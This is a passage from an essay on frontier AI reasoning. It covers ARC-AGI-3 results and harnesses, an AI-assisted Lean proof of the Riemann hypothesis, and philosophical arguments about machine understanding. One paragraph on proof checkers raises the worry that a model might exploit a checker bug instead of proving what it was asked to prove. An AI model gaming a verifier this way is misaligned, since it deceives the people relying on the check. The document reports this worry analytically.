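The 37-point gap between Astra's best scores therefore mainly reflects memory within a game. Astra could work out the rules and plan, but it did much worse when it had to choose what to write down and then rely on its notes. In the Standard harness, it also did better at "none" than at "low". ARC Prize doesn't explain this difference. One possibility is that a model with no private reasoning does more of its work in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

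Which score to use depends on the comparison. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair way to rank models from different companies and believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, since the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings available to every developer who uses the model, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. He objects to a harness that is custom-made for the test or contains knowledge of its format. Before the launch, one such harness, built at Duke University, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

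Poor memory may not be the only reason for the low early scores. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rebuilt five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text, to reduce the need for visual and spatial reasoning. People clearly needed fewer steps than models in the original games, but this advantage did not appear in the text versions. The evidence is weak because there were only five games and the rules could not be exactly the same, but it suggests that the original scores partly measured how well models read a picture made of numbers. ARC Prize argues that reading the screen was not the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 could play well with the Duke harness. But that harness let the model analyse its history with Python code, which may have made the screens easier to interpret.

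The newest reported score is 100%, for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The Brazilian site TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that ARC Prize confirmed the result, but doesn't name the harness. The harness matters because the score would be a gain of a tenth of a point with the Provider Adapter, but with the Standard harness it would mean the new model had overcome its predecessor's difficulty with notes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is also newer than GPT-6 Astra. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* compares it with Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on several other benchmarks but gives no ARC-AGI-3 score.

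### How Astra played

ARC Prize studied recordings of Astra's games and was most struck by its notes. Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did and which moves it planned. In a game about adjustable mechanisms, one plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. In another game, it recorded the turn, its coordinates, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. Other models had written similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's more precise and denser. Opus 5 had already translated some games into algebra in July.

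A third harness, PRO-LONG, also let Astra write and run programs. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It later added programs for combat and for the patrols' movements, and another to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. ARC Prize doesn't compare these runs with human play, because the human testers had no such tools.

In the Provider Adapter runs at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model grasps how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need many more moves than people even after they learned to finish the games. In a statement that OpenAI published with the launch, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, described the result as effectively human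 parity on the benchmark.

This parity is only in the number of moves. The testers earned $5 for each game they solved and nothing extra for solving it in fewer moves, so they had little reason to think before pressing a key to see what happened. Astra could reason at length before each action. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Even so, Astra can't have reached these move counts by trying everything. It must have drawn the right conclusions from a small number of observations.

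### Practice at similar games

A more serious doubt is whether the games were unfamiliar to the models. Opus 5 and Astra came out after ARC-AGI-3 and its 25 public games. Their developers could have built thousands of similar games and rewarded the models for exploring them well, as the foundation believes happened with the earlier puzzles. Neither company has said it did this.

The best outside evidence comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4, level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and that it improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar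 games, though his test can't show what training data Anthropic used. If he is right, part of the ARC-AGI-3 jump from 1.5% to 30.2% came from that training. No comparable evidence is available for Astra.

ARC Prize tried to prevent this when it designed the test. The private games are harder than the public ones and use a wider range of mechanics, with little overlap between the two sets. ARC Prize also checked for pairs of games that were too similar, meaning that a single program could solve both and still be much shorter than two separate solutions. These precautions make it very unlikely that Astra had memorised solutions, and they limit how far practice on copies of the public games would help. They can't rule out that it had learned useful habits, such as testing each key once and looking for matching shapes. ARC Prize tries to discount specially prepared systems, but it can't inspect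 a commercial model's training data.

Many of the human testers had presumably played video games before too, which is no reason to disqualify them. But a model could train on more games of this type than a person could play in a lifetime. The ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't account for this difference in practice, although Chollet's definition of intelligence does.

Keeping some games private also makes the results harder to check. Outside researchers can use the public games, as *VISTA* (2026) did with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but ARC Prize warns that scores on the public games are not a valid measure of progress towards AGI. For the private games, everyone has to rely on ARC Prize's own tests.

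### What small games leave out

ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are much simpler than the real world. Each game has fixed rules, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Each also has a goal chosen by its designers, and players can tell when they have reached it. Someone running a project at work must deal with colleagues who change their minds, information that turns out to be wrong, and disagreement over what counts as success. A high score shows that a model can discover hidden rules and use them efficiently, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle problems where the rules change or nobody has decided on the goal.

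GPT-6.2 Astra reportedly scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but users complained that it stopped during long tasks to ask odd questions and sometimes repeated the same steps. These complaints are anecdotal and come from TecStudio, which was relaying another site's report. The model also scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, the same as GPT-6 Astra, though that would be unsurprising if its gain over GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 was only a tenth of a point.

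## What the new mathematical results show about reasoning

Unsolved mathematical problems avoid much of this doubt about practice and memory, because there is no written answer for a model to memorise. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. What the proof shows about Claude's reasoning depends on whether it is correct, how new its ideas are and which of them came from Claude. Human understanding of the proof is a separate matter, and so far people understand it only in part.

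### What Alpöge steered and what he credits to Claude

The hypothesis is about how evenly prime numbers are spread. Near a large number t, roughly one number in log t is prime (using the natural logarithm), so near a million it is about one in 14. Adding up 1/log t for every number up to a million predicts about 78,630 primes. The true count is 78,498, so the estimate is out by only about 130. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error always stays small in this sense:

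|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C · √x · log x

Here π(x) is the number of primes up to x, Li(x) is the estimate and C is a fixed number. Riemann stated the hypothesis differently, in terms of the zeta function. For s greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis says that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. This is the same 1/2 as in √x, or x^(1/2). There are infinitely many zeros, so checking them one at a time could not prove the hypothesis.

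Alpöge modeled his approach on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov built a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every point he wanted to count, as (x − 3)² has at x = 3. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each point accounts for 10 of them, there are at most 10 points. The method uses derivatives to detect the repeats, but a whole number such as 12 has no derivative, so the method doesn't carry over directly.

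According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift in the chain partly serves the purpose of a repeated zero. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces much of Alpöge's note, in which Alpöge writes that he had the two of them combine two ideas in a simplified "toy" setting, then guided the work to the corresponding case for the primes. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge says Claude made tens of such contributions and "far outpaced me near the finish line". His six-week timeline begins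 with OpenAI's 6 October announcement about Stepanov-style determinants, so he seems to have built partly on a result from a competitor's model.

This account of the division of labour comes from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, the company that sells Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he had asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce the proof, because the company was about to go public. But he doesn't claim that Claude worked alone. Off the Kuff's blog post *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a newspaper report in which Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

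An earlier attempt supports the idea that human guidance mattered. Anthropic had described a case in which Claude was asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but produced a lesser result as a by-product. However, IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that Alpöge's announcement did not say which version of Claude he used. The later success could therefore owe as much to a better model as to better guidance.

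### Whether the proof is correct

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code rather than an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check a mathematical argument. The release probably contains more Lean code than people have ever written, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a specification and a proof as a program that meets it. If an argument goes from "n² is even" to "n is even", a human reader might accept the step without proof, but Lean accepts it only if the file proves it or cites a theorem that Lean has already checked. Many such theorems are in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. A small program called the kernel then checks the finished proof against fixed rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, or on how many failed attempts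 came before it.

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but it cannot check whether that statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained a formal version of the hypothesis, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had to write one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that version more than a year before Alpöge's announcement.

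The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) described the checks volunteers had run. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in his library was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof-checking programs, some written by outside contributors and in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. The two communities declared "full confidence" that it was correct.

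Andrew Sutherland of MIT published his own record of the checks. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), he confirmed that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the five main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also confirmed that the proof covers the Riemann hypothesis and its generalised form for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, but not the still broader versions that mathematicians have conjectured.

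The remaining risk is a fault in the checkers. This became a concern in 2026 because AI models had become good at finding bugs in checkers, and some people wondered whether a model might exploit one instead of proving what it was asked to prove. Joachim Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has never seen an AI agent try this unless someone told it to. His program, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. Alpöge's theorem has been checked more thoroughly than most long proofs on paper. For it to be false, several programs with different designs would have to share an unnoticed error, or the foundations of most modern mathematics would have to be faulty.

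Official recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, which covers events up to the end of November, mentions some technical and terminological complaints but no serious error.

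By contrast, people can read a rival draft by Alessandro Masullo, but nobody can yet say whether it works. Masullo had spent nearly 12 years, without AI, on a proof for a wider family of functions. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the 940-page draft a few hours after Alpöge's announcement. Within about eight hours, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Masullo's former supervisor, Brian Conrad, called the work credible and without major gaps. That is hard to reconcile with page 522, where Masullo left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros. Masullo said the draft was not fit to circulate.

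### Whether the ideas are new

A correct proof of an open problem can use only familiar techniques, combined in a new way. OpenAI's recent results give some idea of how much proofs of open problems can vary in originality.

In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The model's proof covers a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid, and shows that the equations sometimes predict an infinite speed, which is impossible in nature. According to Scientific American, OpenAI says that Lean certified the proof. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced solutions to closely related problems, also with help from AI models. Both teams relied heavily on earlier work by the mathematician Diego Córdoba, according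 to Quanta Magazine. Buckmaster also alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning which method he and Alpöge were using, which OpenAI denies. If he is right, OpenAI's model deserves less credit for choosing the approach, but its proof is no less valid. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result of their own.

OpenAI followed this on 6 October with 722 manuscripts, many of them with Lean proofs, and warned that the results without one could contain errors. (Understanding AI puts the number of significant results at 706.) The most important here was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker claim that the real parts of the zeros all stay below some fixed number less than 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked this proof by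 19 October, which set it apart from other recent AI proofs. They recognised much of it. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the proof used many things people had "toyed with" but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together.

Keating's first impression of the full Riemann proof was that it used something completely different. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since set out the core of the argument in 15 steps, and Root.cz describes the link he found between primes, elliptic curves and theta functions as surprising. One central step constructs objects that must be divisible by a very high power but are too small to be, unless they are zero. For example, a whole number divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ is either zero or at least 2¹⁰⁰, so if it is known to be smaller than that, it must be zero. High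 divisibility plays roughly the same role for whole numbers as repeated zeros did for Stepanov's polynomials.

The proof therefore clearly builds on earlier work, which Alpöge chose. The new part seems to be the connection between Stepanov's setting and the whole numbers, and Alpöge says that Claude supplied much of it. Claude is unlikely to have picked this up from Masullo. Conrad says Masullo's draft takes a completely different approach, and Masullo had avoided AI partly because he didn't trust it with his ideas. In March, Terence Tao of UCLA said that mathematicians prize problems like this one because they expect a solution to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Judging by early readings, the proof contains at least a new connection. But specialists have had only weeks to study it, and they may still trace more of it to existing work, as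 they did with the quasi-Riemann proof.

These results don't settle how much of this ability comes from reinforcement learning, but they make it less important in practice whether a model has learned new skills or just uses known steps better. If a model can combine known steps into a proof that specialists had failed to find for 167 years, calling the proof "only" a combination no longer reveals much about the model's limits.

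### Who understands the proof

Alpöge says he doesn't follow all of the proof. In a footnote he warned that his account of the parts Claude worked out, which he took from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged limited mastery of higher-rank automorphic forms, one of the fields the argument draws on. Conrad called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Conrad's complaint is about how mathematicians should behave and has no bearing on whether the theorem is true.

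The code was of little help to readers at first. Only one of its about 175,000 files contained comments. A volunteer project called rh-trim found that the final argument used 6.6% of the code. The rest built the tools that the argument needed, many of them established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. When the volunteers removed everything the main theorems didn't use, they cut the code by at most 8%, and the trimmed version would not compile.

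On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two much shorter versions. IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* quotes Sernau as explaining that he expanded the definitions into one long, flat argument, looked for simplifications that the divisions between files had hidden, and then reorganised the argument. Some parts needed new arguments. The more readable version has about 300,000 lines, and the compact one has about 76,000, or 113,000 with comments and blank lines. An ordinary computer can build the compact version in an hour or two, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful server. The project's documentation credits Claude with all the code and explanatory text, and the Anthropic staff with direction and suggestions. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Rubinstein finished checking the compact version on 26 November, and Sutherland's checks also succeeded.

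Shorter code is still not an explanation. When the compact version appeared, no mathematician had read it all the way through. Rubinstein is writing an account of the ideas with help from Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The version of 22 November had 265 pages and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, follow the argument step by step, but AI wrote much of them too, and no independent person has reviewed either in full. (Alpöge's remark that a written proof would run to more than 250,000 pages, which many outlets repeated, was a joke, he said on 23 November.)

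At the end of November, mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true and knew the outline of why, but probably no single person could have defended every step at a blackboard. That doesn't mean Claude must understand the proof. Lean's kernel can also check every step, and hardly anyone would say that it understands them. Whether producing the steps differs from checking them in this respect depends on what understanding is, which the next section discusses.

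### How far the results generalise

The exact checks that make mathematics suitable for training also helped with the research. Sernau and Claude could rewrite almost the whole proof in days because Lean would flag any simplification that broke the argument. This advantage is apparently not limited to Anthropic's model. One commenter on the project said that when Sernau's short version appeared, he was about 70% of the way to his own, using GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 subscription. His claim is unverified, and the remaining 30% may have been the hard part.

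Observers disagree about what these results mean for other fields. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing campaigner on the dangers of AI, wrote that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he takes to include improving AI itself. Understanding AI considers the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't reach much beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so that a model could solve the hardest problems there and still struggle to plan a wedding. These positions are partly compatible, since a wedding, like an election campaign, happens only once and nobody can definitely test the plan in advance. They differ mainly over how much important work can be tested as definitely as a mathematical proof.

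The Riemann project included some work that a program could check and some that none could. Lean could check the steps of the proof and the shortening, and Claude did most of that work. No program could check whether Stepanov's method was the right place to start, and Alpöge guided that choice. No program can confirm that an explanation is clear either, and the explanations were still incomplete when the shortening was finished. This pattern fits the view that these models are strongest where exact checks exist. But this is only one project, and readers had been at work for less than two weeks, so the explanations may have progressed slowly only because people need time to read a thousand pages.

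Recent forecasts also give good reason to distrust confident claims about what models will be unable to do. About five weeks before the announcement, Tao had said that the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI, and suggested 2050 as a possible date. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's prize problems by the end of the year. They were wrong about mathematics, where results can be checked exactly and progress was already fast, so their error doesn't show that progress in other fields will be as fast.

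The proof is strong evidence that frontier models reason, but only weak evidence that they do so across many fields. Finding a new route to a 167-year-old theorem is hard to describe as anything other than reasoning, even with an expert choosing the direction. However, a model that had learned to reason this way only where a checker can reject its mistakes would have produced the same proof.

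## What it would mean for a model to understand

People who deny that Lean's kernel understands the proof it checked may have different reasons. Some would say the kernel can't explain the theorem or use its main idea on another problem. Others would say nothing inside it corresponds to the idea of a prime number. Both groups would have to examine Claude before deciding whether it understood the parts of the proof it wrote, but a philosopher who believes that no computer program can understand anything would not need to.

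Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, surveyed the dispute over whether these models understand language, and the physical and social situations that language describes, in any humanlike sense. The dispute was already heated before ChatGPT came out. Mitchell and Krakauer call for definitions of "different modes of understanding", which might differ between machines and people, but, as *Understanding Understanding* (2024) notes, they offer no definition of their own. Without such definitions, people can easily argue about different things. Marcus and his co-author Ernest Davis, for example, collect revealing mistakes, which better models might stop making. Other sceptics argue from how the models work or learn, so no test score would change their minds.

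Understanding is also a separate question from consciousness, which means having experiences such as pain. Several arguments below concern intentionality, the philosophical term for being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, but a person can feel anxious about nothing in particular, so experience can occur without intentionality. Some philosophers think that real understanding requires consciousness, but that claim needs its own argument. Evidence that a model explains physics well would not show that it feels anything.

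### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) makes the best-known argument that no program can understand. Searle was responding to claims about a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had built to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned, and storms out without paying. People who hear this say that he did not eat the hamburger, although that isn't in the story. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained general information about restaurants, and some enthusiasts claimed that it literally understood the story.

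Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions, and they call what he hands back the answers. His argument then runs as follows:

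1. The person in the room carries out the program.
2. The answers are as good as a native speaker's.
3. The person understands no Chinese.
4. A computer running the same program has nothing relevant that the person lacks.
5. Running a program is therefore not enough for understanding, however good the program is.

Searle accepts that machines can think. He considers the brain one such machine, and an artificial machine could think too if it had the same causal powers. He objects to the idea that the right program would be enough for thought on any hardware. A program only specifies operations on symbols according to their shape, so it has "only a syntax but no semantics". He argues that simulating understanding doesn't produce understanding, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

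The "systems reply", which Searle heard at Berkeley, is an objection to the fourth premise. On this view, the person is only one component, and the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rule book, scratch paper and stored symbols. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work in their head. The whole system would then be inside the person, who would still understand no Chinese. Some defenders say that a separate subsystem in the person's head would understand it. Searle replies that this subsystem would have only rules about which squiggle follows which, and nothing to indicate that the story is about hamburgers.

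The memorising step assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, no part of the person does either. That kind of inference often fails. For example, a person's visual system works out distances from small differences between the images in the two eyes, though few people could do the calculation themselves. Searle's other objection is harder to answer. He says his critics credit the system with understanding only because it gives good answers, but whether good answers are enough is what they disagree about. The critics need another reason, such as evidence about what the system contains.

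Searle could say fairly confidently what the rules in Schank's program contained, because people had written them. Nobody wrote the rules that a language model follows, and there are so many that the room is hard to imagine. If a model has 100 billion weights and uses each of them once per token, a person doing one multiplication a second would need about 3,000 years to produce a single token. This is a reason to be less sure of one's intuitions about what such a system would understand, but it doesn't refute the argument, which is meant to hold for any program.

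Researchers at Yale offered the "robot reply", which puts the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects this reply with causal theories of reference, which hold that a word gets its meaning from the right causal connection to the thing it names. Searle first replies that the proposal concedes his main point by adding something beyond symbol manipulation. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the limbs, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes.

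The signals that reach the brain from the eyes are only electrical pulses, and no single neuron has any information about where they came from. This answer therefore commits Searle to the view that the brain does something with these signals that no program could do merely by running. He doesn't say what it is, and he leaves it to science to determine which other materials could do it.

Searle had also responded to an early version of the *Nature* comment's argument that people should judge machines by behaviour, as they judge one another. He agreed that if a robot behaved like a person and nobody knew anything more about it, it would be rational to credit it with a mind. But he thought people should stop doing so once they learned that a formal program produced the behaviour. In his view, people find out about minds through behaviour, but it doesn't follow that having a mind consists in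 behaving that way.

### A machine that only looks up answers

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives a different argument against using behaviour as the standard. It describes a machine like the look-up table that Maudlin used against the *Nature* comment. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines a very large team of programmers listing every such conversation in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

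When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints its fourth sentence, and so on. It can respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, and the same argument applies to understanding.

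Nobody could build this machine. Block assumes, admittedly arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his target is a claim about what intelligence is. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour counts against it, not the nature of its processes. Even if that is right, testers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour, so they can still learn something by looking inside.

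The impossibility does matter for real models. Even a trillion weights is only 10¹², so a model that can discuss almost anything can't have stored all the conversations and must compute its answers from much less stored information. But some ways of doing this involve no understanding. Block also describes a hybrid that combines a fairly small store of conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to keywords. If someone mentioned their father, ELIZA might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. Its maker's secretary once asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

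Block's argument leaves much more room for machine intelligence than the Chinese room does, because it rules out only one kind of processing. He says a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could be intelligent in its own right, even if it didn't work as people do. He admits that he can't say exactly how rich the processing must be.

### Learning a language from text alone

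Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, starts from the Chinese room and asks what is missing from it. Suppose someone has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. If they already speak another language, this is very hard but perhaps possible, because people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar using their first language and their knowledge of the world. If Chinese would be their first language, Harnad thinks it is impossible, since each definition leads only to more meaningless symbols. He adds in a note that access to all of Chinese literature would not help. A model in text-only pretraining is in a similar situation, since every token is an arbitrary number.

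Harnad proposed grounding some words in perception. A learner first works out from many examples which visual features distinguish horses from everything else, and attaches the word "horse" to them. It does the same for "stripes". It can then learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise a zebra the first time it sees one. He suggested that neural networks could link the names to the sensory features. Language models are neural networks, but a model trained only on text has no sensory features to link its words to.

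Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned this into an argument about language models in particular. They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions in a language, I is the set of communicative intents (what speakers want to get across), and M is the set of pairs (e, i) in which someone can use expression e to convey intent i. Understanding means working out i from e. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window the speaker wants someone to open. A language model's training text contains only expressions, which Bender and Koller call form. They argue that form alone doesn't carry enough information to learn M, so a model trained only on form can't learn meaning, however much text it has.

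They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never come across coconuts or rope, so it repeats something B often said, such as "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, a bear attacks A. She has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't help.

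The octopus is easier to test than the Chinese room because Bender and Koller predict that its answers will eventually go wrong. Searle assumes that the answers are perfect and denies that this is enough for understanding. When Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

That evidence was soon out of date. The essay *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts that the blogger Gwern Branwen tried some of the same prompts on GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, which got the arithmetic questions right and, with some coaxing, gave reasonable advice about the bear. Bender and Koller had suggested that simple arithmetic was beyond any pure language model. In their defense, the essay says they meant the bear to illustrate what the octopus lacks, and that repeating official advice on bears is different from inventing a weapon. But it also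 points out that they predict only that the octopus will eventually fail some test, which no number of passed tests can disprove.

A sceptic can also explain away each success. In 2015, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of the people behind a test of common sense called the Winograd Schema Challenge, what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She said it would mean the test was not what its designers had thought. She turned out to be right. Later work found patterns in the questions that made them easier than intended. But a sceptic who always answers this way can never learn from a test that they were wrong.

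The premise most open to doubt is that form carries too little information. People write constantly about what they want and why, and *To Dissect an Octopus* asks why the octopus couldn't in principle learn exactly how B responds to any message. Bender and Koller reply that people keep forming new intents, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many responses. This reply assumes that the octopus can only memorise. Block's machine does work that way, but a language model can't, because it couldn't store enough responses.

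The best-known slogan for this kind of scepticism, "stochastic parrots", comes from the title of a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Weights & Biases' *Emily M. Bender — Language Models and Linguistics* covers both the paper and the octopus. "Stochastic" means involving chance, and a stochastic parrot is a system that strings words together according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. Language models do choose tokens by probability, but that leaves open how they calculate the probabilities.

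### Whether images, tools and action supply the missing connection

Frontier models no longer train only on text, so the octopus argument in its original form doesn't apply to them. Bender and Koller describe a model that trains on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs. It couldn't answer a question about how many dogs in a picture are jumping, because nothing connects the word "dog" with any of the pictures. Training on captioned pictures supplies that connection. Bender and Koller accept that a model can learn meaning from such data to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend.

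Programming is an even clearer case. Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program as the function that turns its inputs into outputs, and argue that a model can't learn this from code it has never seen run. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks involves running the code, so by their definition the training contains information about meaning. They also count file systems among the things language can be about, so an agent that deletes a file and checks that it is gone is interacting with what the word "file" refers to.

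Harnad sets a higher standard. He warns against building a complete symbol system and then attaching a camera, because connecting words to the world in the right way is nearly the whole problem. Training on images and text together is closer to what he proposed, since a network learns which visual features go with which names. But his full test requires a system to discriminate, identify, manipulate and describe the things its words refer to as well as a person does, and labelling photographs is a small part of that. The ARC-AGI-3 games add action, but only in tiny artificial worlds that the model receives as text.

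Understanding words for what other people mean or want may require something more. Bender and Koller cite research on how children learn language through joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and both know it. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. This evidence is about children, though, and a machine might learn in another way. Searle argues that none of these additions would produce understanding, because to the person inside the robot they are just more symbols.

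The grounding objection is therefore much weaker for words such as "loop", "file" or "zebra" than for "thirst" or "grief". A model has plenty of descriptions of thirst and grief to learn from, but no body or life of its own to connect them with.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

People usually judge that someone understands something if they can explain it, apply it, extend it to new cases and correct their own mistakes about it. A pupil may know that dividing by a half means multiplying by two without seeing why. A pupil who understands can explain that 3 ÷ ½ is the number of halves in three, and can work out how many half-litre bottles three litres will fill. They can extend the idea to 3 ÷ 0.1, and if they get 1.5 for 3 ÷ ½, they notice that it must be wrong.

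These abilities come in degrees, and a system can have some without the others. *Understanding Understanding* therefore proposes a framework of questions, answers and explanations that people can adapt to their purpose. A driver and a mechanic both understand cars, but they have to answer different questions about them. *To Dissect an Octopus* draws on a similar view from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who treats understanding as a wide range of capabilities. Some are trivial for a machine, and others may be as hard as building a general intelligence.

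By this standard, Lean's kernel has no understanding of the Riemann proof, but Claude probably has some, since it helped find and shorten the proof. An advantage of this account is that researchers can test it without first settling what intentionality is.

Its weakness, as Block identified, is that a system can produce the right behaviour in the wrong way. His machine would even explain itself well, because the programmers would have stored the explanations. No real model can store enough for that, but a model can learn surface patterns that let it answer test questions correctly without grasping the idea being tested. A few correct answers are therefore weak evidence of understanding.

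### Understanding as internal structure

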